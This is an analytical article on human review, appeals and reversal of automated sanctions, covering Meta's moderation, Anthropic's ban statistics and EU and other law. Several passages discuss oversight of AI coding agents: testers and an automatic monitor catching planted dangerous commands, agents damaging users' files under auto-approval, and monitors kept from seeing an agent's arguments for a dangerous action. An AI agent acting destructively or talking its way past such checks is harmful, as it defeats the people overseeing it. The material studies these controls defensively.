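Several field studies found that human decision-makers were more independent of algorithms. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that disagreed about which tenth of the ranking more than 70% of applicants belonged in. They then chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

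That experiment measured whether the score changed decisions but could not show whether those decisions were right. The officers were also in a very different position from a reviewer who sees only a flag and a "confirm" button. They had essays, recommendation letters and other material to judge by, and they were not asked to approve the score as a decision.

Experienced staff can also be right when they disagree with a risk score. Lee and colleagues cite research on a child welfare hotline whose workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, social workers sometimes declined to investigate children with high risk scores. Those children later suffered about as much harm as the average child in the control group, and the results showed no significant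 benefit from relying a little more on the score.

The difference seems to depend partly on what the reviewer knows. Hotline workers hear details that a risk score may leave out. Michigan's examiners had little basis for disagreeing with the program when they applied the same rules to the same wage records.

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves one harmless request after another may stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts asking permission to run a command or change a file. Those users were permitting actions rather than imposing sanctions, but the habit is equally dangerous in enforcement, where approving a request means banning someone.

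Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of single commands but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. The rejection rate for plans is a better clue, and it suggests that people do object when asked fewer, more meaningful questions.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

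Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automatic check the default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Even so, its figures suggest that the testers' mistakes were not independent of the check's. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. They were therefore weakest where a second opinion would have been most useful, and adding them to the check would have raised its catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

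People can also skip review entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

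### When flags arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose that the 10,940 flags in the example arrive every day, a careful review takes three minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases. One reviewer can handle 120 flags, so the operator needs 92 reviewers. With only 80, the team can handle 9,600, and the backlog grows by

10,940 − 9,600 = 1,340 cases a day

After 30 days, 40,200 cases are waiting, more than four days' work, and the wait will keep growing unless something changes. To keep up, the team could spend only about 2 minutes 38 seconds on each case, or 79 seconds with 40 reviewers. Reviewers with so little time to investigate the average flag will be tempted to accept the machine's recommendations.

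A surge is worse. In an earlier example, a detector that normally flagged 200 accounts a day flagged 20,000 in one morning. A team able to review 240 a day would end that day with a backlog of 19,760. With 200 new flags arriving each day after that, the team could reduce the backlog by only 40 a day, so clearing it case by case would take 494 days. This is another reason to check a random sample first.

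Extra safeguards can also add to the queue. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) covers approvals that become outdated. In one example, an AI agent correctly approves a $4,800 insurance payment under a rule that requires senior review from $5,000. Before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The system cancels the approval because a fact it relied on has changed, and sends the case to a person.

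Researchers replayed 42 hand-written cases, containing 43 proposed actions, through their system and a simpler one that never rechecked an approval. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the simpler system and one under theirs. But their system sent 14 actions to a person for review, compared with five under the simpler system.

Bhadane and colleagues warn that these counts do not estimate how many reviewers a real organisation would need, because they wrote the cases themselves and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. But if a real team were already busy 60% of the time, a similar increase would require about 168% of its capacity. An operator should therefore measure the extra load before introducing such a check.

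Confirmations of sanctions can also become outdated. If a reviewer confirms a ban on Monday and the user passes an identity check on Tuesday, a ban that takes effect on Wednesday rests on an outdated confirmation. The system should request a new confirmation when relevant evidence changes, so it needs a list of which changes are relevant. In a separate test with no outdated approvals, a version that rechecked after every change made 74 needless rechecks, while one that rechecked only when relevant facts changed made none.

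### Keeping review independent

Reviewers need evidence that the detector did not have. In Michigan's interim review, 15% of the reversals followed contact with the claimant that produced new information, and another 7.5% relied on information that arrived after the original decision. For a suspended account, the new evidence might be an identity check or the user's explanation.

How the system presents the evidence also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice data into a report and asks to send the report. A reviewer who sees only a bare prompt has no sign that anything is wrong.

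Volunteers who saw bare prompts approved 55% of the forbidden actions and 92% of the legitimate ones. Those who saw the user's original instruction beside a statement of what the action would do, with links to the supporting records, approved 24% of the forbidden actions and 86% of the legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from having more information. A plain log of the same facts reduced approvals of forbidden actions to 32.5%, and the difference between that and 24% could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked evidence and 16 with the bare prompt, so better review would require about twice as many reviewers.

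Hiding the machine's score from reviewers can also help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people checked facts with AI predictions. They generally gave the predictions too little weight, but they put in less effort themselves when the AI was confident. Reviewers would therefore scrutinize an overconfident detector least in the cases where scrutiny was most needed. Similarly, Anthropic shows its automatic check the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for a dangerous action.

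But a score can contain useful information. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a court ruling against a party who hadn't responded. Reviewers who saw AI recommendations accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them, and on most requirements they did better than the AI alone. A reasonable compromise is to ask for the reviewer's own judgment first, then show the score and let the reviewer reconsider.

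Operators can measure independence by planting cases with known answers. Accounts that earlier reviews wrongly confirmed make good test cases because they resemble real mistakes. The system can discard the test results so that nobody loses access. If a reviewer clears all 60 planted innocent accounts, the operator can be about 95% confident that the reviewer would wrongly confirm fewer than 5% of similar accounts. The operator should plant guilty accounts too, or a reviewer could pass by clearing everyone.

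Rejection rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the example, the independent reviewer rejects about 88% of the flags and the one who copies rejects about 19%. Since 91% of the flagged accounts are innocent, 19% is clearly too low. But if the detector were 97% precise, even a perfect reviewer would reject only 3%. The operator therefore needs an estimate of the detector's precision, and should not set a rejection target, because reviewers could meet it by picking cases at random.

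A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two make separate mistakes. Using the same error rates as before:

| Who must confirm | Guilty banned | Innocent banned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Two of two | 770 | 25 | 97% |
| Two of three | 923 | 72 | 93% |

Requiring both reviewers to confirm a sanction adds only about 12% to the work if the second reviewer sees just the roughly 1,350 cases that the first one confirmed. But the second reviewer would then know that a colleague had already found each account guilty. Mixing in some cases that the first reviewer rejected would prevent this.

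A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose every reviewer would misjudge the same 3% of innocent accounts, as part of the original 5% error rate. Two reviewers would then ban about 304 innocent users, and precision would be about 72% instead of 97%. In Michigan, any number of examiners using averaged wages would have reached the same wrong answer.

### Meta's second review

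Meta has used a second review on Facebook and Instagram since 2013. Its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that when the company's systems or reviewers decide that certain posts, pages or profiles break the rules, other people check the decision before it takes effect. Difficult cases can go through several levels of review and, in rare instances, reach the company's leadership.

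Originally, only those on Meta's lists got this protection. In October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. They included journalists, human rights defenders, politicians and high-value advertisers. Meta included the advertisers partly "to protect revenue". Until September 2020, most employees could add someone to the lists.

In December 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, criticised the system for giving extra protection to users chosen largely for business reasons. Because the second review comes before enforcement, a harmful post by a listed user could also stay up while it waited for review. Ordinary users' posts had neither this delay nor this protection from mistakes.

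Meta had already begun to open part of the system to everyone. A ranking program now chooses most cases by the probability that the decision is wrong, the severity of the sanction, the sensitivity of the topic and the number of people likely to see the post. It still factors in who the user is, based largely on the lists. Meta also sends some reviewed cases back for a majority vote, with more reviews for posts that are spreading widely or could do more harm.

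Ranking by the probability of error and the severity of the sanction fits the cost rule, because both increase the expected harm of a wrongful sanction. Audience size is a less complete guide, because an unknown person whose account is wrongly disabled may lose their photos and contacts, while wrongly removing a celebrity's post affects many people a little. When Meta described the system in 2021, it was reviewing several thousand cases a day and acting on millions of pieces of content, so most people whose posts it removed got no second review before the removal.

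## Appeals and reversal

People whose cases nobody reviews in advance have to rely on an appeal, which is a request for a new decision from someone who can reverse the first one.

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta told her only that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. AI chatbots answered her, but she never reached a person. The reports don't establish whether Ault broke a rule, and the appeal was unlikely to settle this because it gave her no specific accusation to answer.

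### What a working appeal needs

The first requirement is notice, which has to reach users through a channel other than the account that the system has just closed. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) advises companies to tell users, in a language they understand, the rule, the sanction and the ways to appeal. It adds that banned users should still be able to see the reasons for the decision.

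A reason is specific enough if an innocent person could use it to show what went wrong. "Fraud and deception" could refer to any of hundreds of posts, while a link to one post and the sentence of the rule it allegedly broke give the user something to dispute. Vague reasons are a common complaint. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the EU's platform rules in 2025. According to heise online's *DSA Report*, people mainly criticised poor explanations for account suspensions and a lack of transparency about removed content.

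The user also needs access to the evidence. In 2025 Meta banned six accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, whose group JuneteenthNY commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for alleged child exploitation material. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese article based on a New York Times investigation, describes how she searched the group's photo archive for the offending post and found nothing. She then remembered that Meta had recently warned her of suspicious sign-ins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. Hackers had taken over her accounts. Meta could not have sent her illegal images, but if it had told her when and where the offending activity took place, she could have pointed to those sign-ins immediately.

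Someone independent of the first decision has to judge the appeal. The Oversight Board considers appeals ineffective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process", because the same inputs will give the same result. As with human confirmation, new evidence helps most, so a different AI model that reads the user's explanation might help more than a person who sees only the original flag.

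An operator can ignore a deadline if missing it has no consequence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU, asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide in the user's favor by default if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days. But its decisions aren't binding, so a default decision may change nothing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives an average of 65 days per decision.

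The user's status during an appeal matters as much as the deadline. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers, until Meta accused them of fraud in March 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, quotes the reply to their appeal: "All your information will be permanently deleted." Meta later admitted that the ban was a mistake and restored the account, which it could not have done if it had already deleted the data. Users have up to six months to take a suspension to Appeals Centre Europe, and a decision takes about two more, so an operator would need to keep a banned user's data for at least eight months to leave that route open.

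Restoring full access to everyone who appeals would give abusers a reason to appeal. Read-only access during an appeal is a compromise that lets users read messages, download photos, and gather evidence for their case, but not post or contact anyone.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the company planned to rely less on outside moderators. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company switches to AI-first enforcement only when the AI has consistently outperformed existing systems in tests. In tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

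The same page says that people make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". But Constantin reports that Meta planned to have AI handle appeals as well as bans, and that it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. Both accounts could be true if automation rejects most appeals and only some reach a person for a final decision. But a user told within minutes that the case is closed, as Ault was, has probably not had a careful human review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

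The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. According to 凤凰网科技, Meta concluded that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including JuneteenthNY's. Meta restored these two but maintained that the bans were correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. By Meta's own findings, four of the five owners had done nothing wrong.

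The Hansons' appeal failed, and Rodney sent identity documents, complained to regulators and messaged Meta employees without success. Meta restored the accounts only after a newspaper asked about them. Five accounts that the newspaper selected can't show how common such errors are. They are better evidence about appeals than about the new AI, since Meta said its older automated tools had imposed all five bans.

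#### The Oversight Board's findings

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. Meta had banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had reached the decision. Meta found the threats only after the journalist complained twice through employees she knew.

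The Board also found that Meta's explanations of its penalties contradicted each other. On one page, a user could receive a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes (recorded violations), but on another it was after ten. On Instagram, Meta's only penalty between a warning and a permanent ban was to block an account from broadcasting live, which it had done to this user ten times. Many people never broadcast live, and only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can.

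More than 750 public comments added complaints about appeals. Some people said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and others said they couldn't appeal at all. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The comments show that such complaints are widespread, but not how often they are justified, because people with a grievance are the most likely to write and guilty users may also deny the charge. The Board called much of this evidence anecdotal.

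Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. The principles include written appeals, human review of borderline cases, and disclosure of automation's role. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* quotes Meta welcoming the decision.

#### What Meta's accuracy figures leave out

Meta told the New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10% more violations. Missing a violation is also a mistake, so the tools could make fewer mistakes without imposing fewer wrongful sanctions.

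Suppose a collection of posts contains 1,000 violations. Staff find 600 of them, miss 400 and wrongly remove 60 harmless posts, for a total of 460 mistakes. A tool that finds 10% more violations finds 660 and misses 340. If it also makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, it makes about 400, of which about 60 are wrongful removals. Both of Meta's figures would be correct, but about as many innocent people would be affected as before.

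Even if the 13% refers only to wrongful removals per decision, Meta would cancel the improvement by making 15% more decisions. The figures also combine all rules, so they could improve overall if a tool got much better on spam but worse on child safety, where a single mistake can lead to someone losing their account. They also don't cover what happens after a mistake, which was the main complaint of the people who lost their accounts.

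According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said that the models still remove harmless content and are being rolled out too fast for the amount of oversight. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training data included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A model trained on these decisions can learn from the mistakes reviewers corrected, but also pick up the ones they missed. If Meta used the same model for both bans and appeals, the appeals would probably repeat those missed mistakes.

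### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Operators often publish an overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed. This rate is a poor measure of how many sanctions are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those sanctioned.

Suppose an operator imposes 10,000 sanctions and 1,000 of them are wrong. Appeals come from 200 of the people wrongly sanctioned and 100 of those rightly sanctioned. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they overturn 200 of 300, or 67%, although only 10% of all the sanctions were wrong.

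In general, let e be the share of sanctions that are wrong, a the share of wrongly sanctioned people who appeal, and g the share of rightly sanctioned people who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes, then

overturn rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × g)

In the example, a is 20% and g is about 1.1%. The overturn rate can change a great deal while the error rate stays at 10%:

| Appeals from wrongly sanctioned people | Appeals from rightly sanctioned people | How appeals are decided | Overturn rate |
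|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | All correctly | 67% |
| 200 | 3,800 | All correctly | 5% |
| 200 | 100 | Reviewers reject half the valid appeals | 33% |
| 200 | 100 | The original model repeats its decision | 0% |

The last row is the most misleading, because an operator whose appeals process never corrects mistakes could report that no appeals succeeded and present this as evidence that its sanctions were perfect.

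A random audit avoids this problem. The operator picks sanctions at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and has careful reviewers decide each case again. If they reviewed 500 sanctions from the example, they would find about 50 mistakes, and the operator could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was between roughly 7% and 13%. At three minutes a case, the audit would take 25 hours.

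The audit also shows how well appeals work. If about 1,000 sanctions are wrong and appeals have reversed 200, about 800 innocent people are still under sanction. The overturn rate of 67% does not measure how many wrongful sanctions remain.

If an audit's reviewers see the same evidence as the detector and miss half of its mistakes, they will report an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. They therefore need to ask some of the people in the sample for their side. An operator should also sample each rule's sanctions separately, since a rule that accounts for one sanction in 1,000 will probably not appear in a general sample of 500. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits of how AI moderation performs, along with independent oversight.

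### How Meta estimates its wrongful removals

Meta's false positive volume is its estimate of how many harmless posts and other items it wrongly removes. For each type of violation, Meta uses a sample to estimate the share of removals that were wrong, multiplies that share by the total number of removals of that type, and then adds up the results. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on who appeals.

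Suppose that in one quarter Meta removes 200 million items as spam with 99% precision and 5 million for inciting violence with 80% precision. The estimate is

200 million × 1% + 5 million × 20% = 2 million + 1 million = 3 million

Overall precision in this example is about 98.5%. Applying that figure to the violence removals would give about 73,000 mistakes instead of a million, because most removals are spam.

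The method can undercount mistakes in small categories because Meta uses the precision of the next broader category when a category has too few samples. For example, if a faulty rule removed 10,000 items, half of them harmless, and Meta used a broader category's precision of 95%, it would count 500 mistakes instead of 5,000.

Meta first published its global precision in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. In a passage that Social Media Today quotes, the company put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These figures are consistent because the 0.1% is a share of everything people posted, most of which Meta never touched, while precision is a share of removals, of which up to about one in ten was a mistake. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* reports at least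 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

The metric counts content, not accounts, so it doesn't measure the bans that the Hansons and Rodney complained about. It also counts every item equally, so wrongly removing a joke adds as much to the total as wrongly removing a shop's most important advertisement.

### Bans, appeals and reversals in numbers

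Anthropic publishes how many user accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. The first row below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025) and the last from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays the company's figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
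|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. Within a year, that number rose more than sixteenfold.

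The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled between the last two periods in the table. More of the bans may have been wrong, or reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes; the published counts fit either explanation. The percentages are approximate because some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

The counts give a rough range of wrongful bans. If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those whose appeals succeeded, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since innocent users have more reason to appeal, but it could be too low if reviewers rejected many valid appeals. An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen bans would narrow the range considerably.

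European figures are larger and come from several stages of appeal. Under EU law, users can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports platforms' reversals of their own decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the independent bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin.

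| Cases | Number | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the platforms themselves, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions, April 2025–March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |
| The same, where it could review the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| The same, account suspensions it could review | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User Rights, all concluded cases, 2025 | Not given | 84.4% |
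| User Rights, cases it reviewed in substance | Not given | 72.1% |

The 88% overturn rate includes 7,378 default decisions, which Appeals Centre Europe made without reviewing the content because the platform hadn't sent it. The 59% rate includes complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. When users complained that a platform had wrongly removed their content, the centre overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions it could review.

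Account suspensions produced the most requests to Appeals Centre Europe but the fewest real reviews. It received more than 14,000 requests and accepted over 5,000, but platforms gave it the evidence in fewer than 150 cases, under 3% of those it accepted. The platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, and sometimes sent only the short description from the user's profile. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

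The suspensions the centre reviewed may not be typical, because the platforms' ability or willingness to send evidence determined which cases it saw. The centre also refuses disputes over hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Rodney's case involved both, so even an EU resident in her position could not have used it.

### Appeals as an alarm

Appeals can reveal a faulty rule even if they are a poor measure of the overall error rate. Suppose a rule averages four appeals a day. If appeals arrive independently, random variation will produce 12 or more in a day only about once in three years. An operator that sees 12 should review the rule immediately, without waiting for all 12 decisions.

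If the rule caught ten times as many abusers as usual during an attack, appeals would probably increase even if it was working well. The operator should therefore also watch the share of sanctions that people appeal and what they write in their appeals. In November 2025, several YouTube creators complained that the company had linked them to the same unfamiliar channel, and that shared detail was a better clue than the number of complaints.

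An alarm of this kind could find faults that a periodic audit would miss. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for "a very brief period" (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). A quarterly average could hide a fault that lasted a day, but the people it affected would notice at once.

For appeals to warn of false positives, the system has to record which rule and which version of the detector caused each sanction. Users also need space to explain what happened, and a person or program has to read their explanations. Software can group appeals that mention the same kind of picture or the same linked account. If a system closes every case within minutes, the number of appeals may still rise, but nobody will learn what they have in common.

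Once the operator confirms that a rule is faulty, it should review every sanction the rule imposed. If a fifth of wrongly sanctioned people appeal, 40 valid appeals mean about 200 people were wrongly sanctioned, and deciding only the appeals would leave about 160 of them under sanction. People who don't appeal may not have seen or understood the notice. The operator can switch the rule off, replace severe sanctions with a narrow hold, and check a random sample of the cases. If almost all the sampled sanctions are wrong, it can reverse the whole group at once. Otherwise it has to decide the cases individually, starting with the most severe sanctions.

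Decisions by outside bodies can reveal problems too. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use trends in these decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. For example, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65% of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, and 45% of those it reviewed under their hate speech rules. This difference is a good reason to audit the restricted goods and services rules first, though it doesn't prove that they are applied less accurately, because users chose which cases to bring.

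An alarm based on appeals is slow when people take days to notice a sanction, and abusers could trigger it by filing many appeals at once. It should therefore start a review rather than automatically cancel the rule's sanctions.

### Reversing every copy

A successful appeal has to undo everything that followed from the sanction. In one case from Romania, TikTok suspended an account over a post it considered hateful. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed and recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the strike against the user, which TikTok did. If TikTok had restored only the post, the remaining strike would have left the user closer to another suspension.

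A sanction can spread beyond the original account. Some people told the Oversight Board that they had opened a new account to get help with a ban, and that Meta had then disabled it because banned users may not open another. If the first ban was wrong, the second had no basis either. Organisations can face a similar problem when they lose access to an AI service. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* argues that access, administrative control and billing may end up in different states after a ban, so each may need to be fixed separately.

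Automatically reversing every linked sanction when one is overturned would sometimes go too far. When Meta banned the Instagram user who had threatened the journalist, it also disabled the user's linked accounts, two of which had targeted her too. If Meta had reversed the first ban, it would still have had evidence against those two accounts. The system should restore accounts that it sanctioned only because of the link, and reconsider any that have separate evidence against them.

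A mistaken decision can also remain in training data after it is reversed. If a model learns from past enforcement decisions, the operator has to correct the label on each reversed case, or the next version may repeat the mistake. Information that one company shares with others also needs correcting. The Oversight Board proposed that platforms share details of accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, but its outline doesn't include a way to withdraw a mistaken report. Without one, a user who wins an appeal on one platform could remain under suspicion on the others.

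To find all these copies, the system can give each sanction an identifier and attach it to every strike, linked ban and shared report that the sanction causes. After a reversal, it searches for the identifier, corrects or reopens each entry, and checks that the person can sign in. The last check is necessary because bans can remain in place after reviewers clear the users, as happened at Discord.

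Public documents about AI agents rarely describe ways to appeal or reverse an agent's actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, manuals and other public sources on systems that act on a user's behalf. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the system did, two clearly described a way to recover from a wrong action, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. Developers may have controls that they don't publish. If an agent wrongly revokes someone's access, a detailed log helps that person only if they can refer to the entry and ask someone to restore their access.

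A user who wins an appeal to an outside body may still not get the account or post back. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Meta carried out around half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions against it up to August 2025. But that share excludes cases in which Meta did not reply to the centre, which left users no better off than if Meta had rejected their cases.

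## What the law requires

Some people and firms already have a legal right to notice, a delay, a human decision or an appeal. No single law gives all four to everyone, and each law covers only certain operators and sanctions.

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online services that host users' content. Other EU laws protect people who find work through apps (the Platform Work Directive), restrict decisions that computers make about individuals (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), and set duties for AI systems in sensitive uses (the AI Act). Seattle has an ordinance on deactivating app workers, and the United Kingdom regulates how banks close accounts.

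| Law | Who it protects | Wait before the sanction | Where a person must take part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Users in the EU, including firms | A warning before some suspensions | Decisions on complaints | Fully in force since February 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive | People working through apps | None | Any restriction, suspension or closure of an account | Four of 27 states met the deadline |
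| GDPR, Article 22 | Individuals | None | Decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk AI | None | Oversight of the system | Start postponed to December 2027 under a May 2026 agreement |
| Seattle ordinance | App workers, except ride-hailing drivers | 14 days | Decisions on challenges | In force since January 2025 |
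| UK account closure rules | Bank and payment customers | 90 days | None | Cover contracts made since 28 April 2026 |

### Notice and reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to explain why they removed or demoted a post, or suspended or closed an account. The explanation must reach the user by the time the restriction takes effect. It must include the facts, the rule the user allegedly broke, how to challenge the decision, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

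Companies don't have to explain action against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mostly means spam. A user whom a detector mistakes for a spammer is still entitled to an explanation, but the company won't send one because it believes the exception applies. Since spam makes up most of what large platforms remove, this could leave many wrongly sanctioned users without an explanation.

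Article 17 also applies only when the company considers something the user provided to be illegal or against its terms. It therefore probably doesn't cover a lock imposed because the company suspects a thief has taken over the account. Google's suspension of Noah and Microsoft's mistaken Entra alerts were both of this kind.

The social network X restricted the visibility of Dutch user Danny Mekić's account after its system linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. The post was about a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had not given him the clear reasons that Article 17 requires. Platforms also have to send their explanations to a public EU database, but the number of entries doesn't show whether users can understand them, and complaints to Germany's regulator suggest that many can't.

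App workers have stronger rights on paper. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them. If such a system contributes to a suspension, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day it starts. The GDPR already requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had not told its drivers enough about such decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, interprets this to mean that telling drivers their accounts are deactivated is not enough.

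A UK bank that closes an account must explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it. The bank may have to stay silent if explaining would be unlawful, for example because it would alert a suspected money launderer to an investigation. An innocent customer may therefore learn nothing that would help clear up the suspicion. In Seattle, a company must also give a worker the records it relied on for its decision, which makes it easier to challenge a mistaken identity or a false report.

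### Waiting time

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance normally requires a company to give a worker 14 days' notice before deactivating them. The company may act immediately for egregious misconduct, such as assault or theft, but must then normally finish its investigation within 14 days. The ordinance also prohibits deactivation based solely on a worker's average customer rating.

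The exception depends on the accusation, so a false report of assault can remove the worker's 14 days of protection. The investigation deadline limits the harm, but two weeks without income can still be serious.

Until June 2027, the city's labour standards office can enforce only part of the ordinance, mainly procedural requirements such as notice, and does not rule on whether individual deactivations were justified. Its early enforcement record will therefore show little about how many workers companies wrongly deactivate.

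In the UK, a bank or payment company must give at least 90 days' notice before it closes an account held under an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026. Most existing accounts predate that change and still have the earlier two-month minimum. No closure with the full 90 days' notice could take effect under the new rules before 27 July 2026, so there is very little evidence about compliance.

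The bank can close an account sooner if it reasonably believes someone is using the account for serious crime, or if it cannot complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires. Separate rules allow it to block a card or online access immediately when it suspects fraud. A customer can therefore have 90 days' notice of closure but be unable to use the account for some of that time. The notice still gives the customer time to complain and look for another bank.

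Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period, with no minimum number of days. Besides the number of illegal items a user posted, a platform has to weigh what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended.

The warning rule covers only this type of misuse. Platforms can suspend users for other reasons under their own terms, and the Act's preamble leaves them free to take stricter measures over serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. A user may therefore receive no warning in the cases where a false accusation does the most harm.

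Another EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, gives businesses that sell through online marketplaces or app stores a longer notice period. A platform must give a business 30 days' notice and reasons before ending its whole service to that business, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated breaches of the platform's terms. The European Commission proposed repealing this regulation in November 2025.

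### A human decision

The Platform Work Directive contains the strictest rule. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Seattle's ordinance, the directive makes no exception for serious misconduct. If a detector flags a driver as dangerous at 3 a.m., the platform needs someone on duty to approve the suspension.

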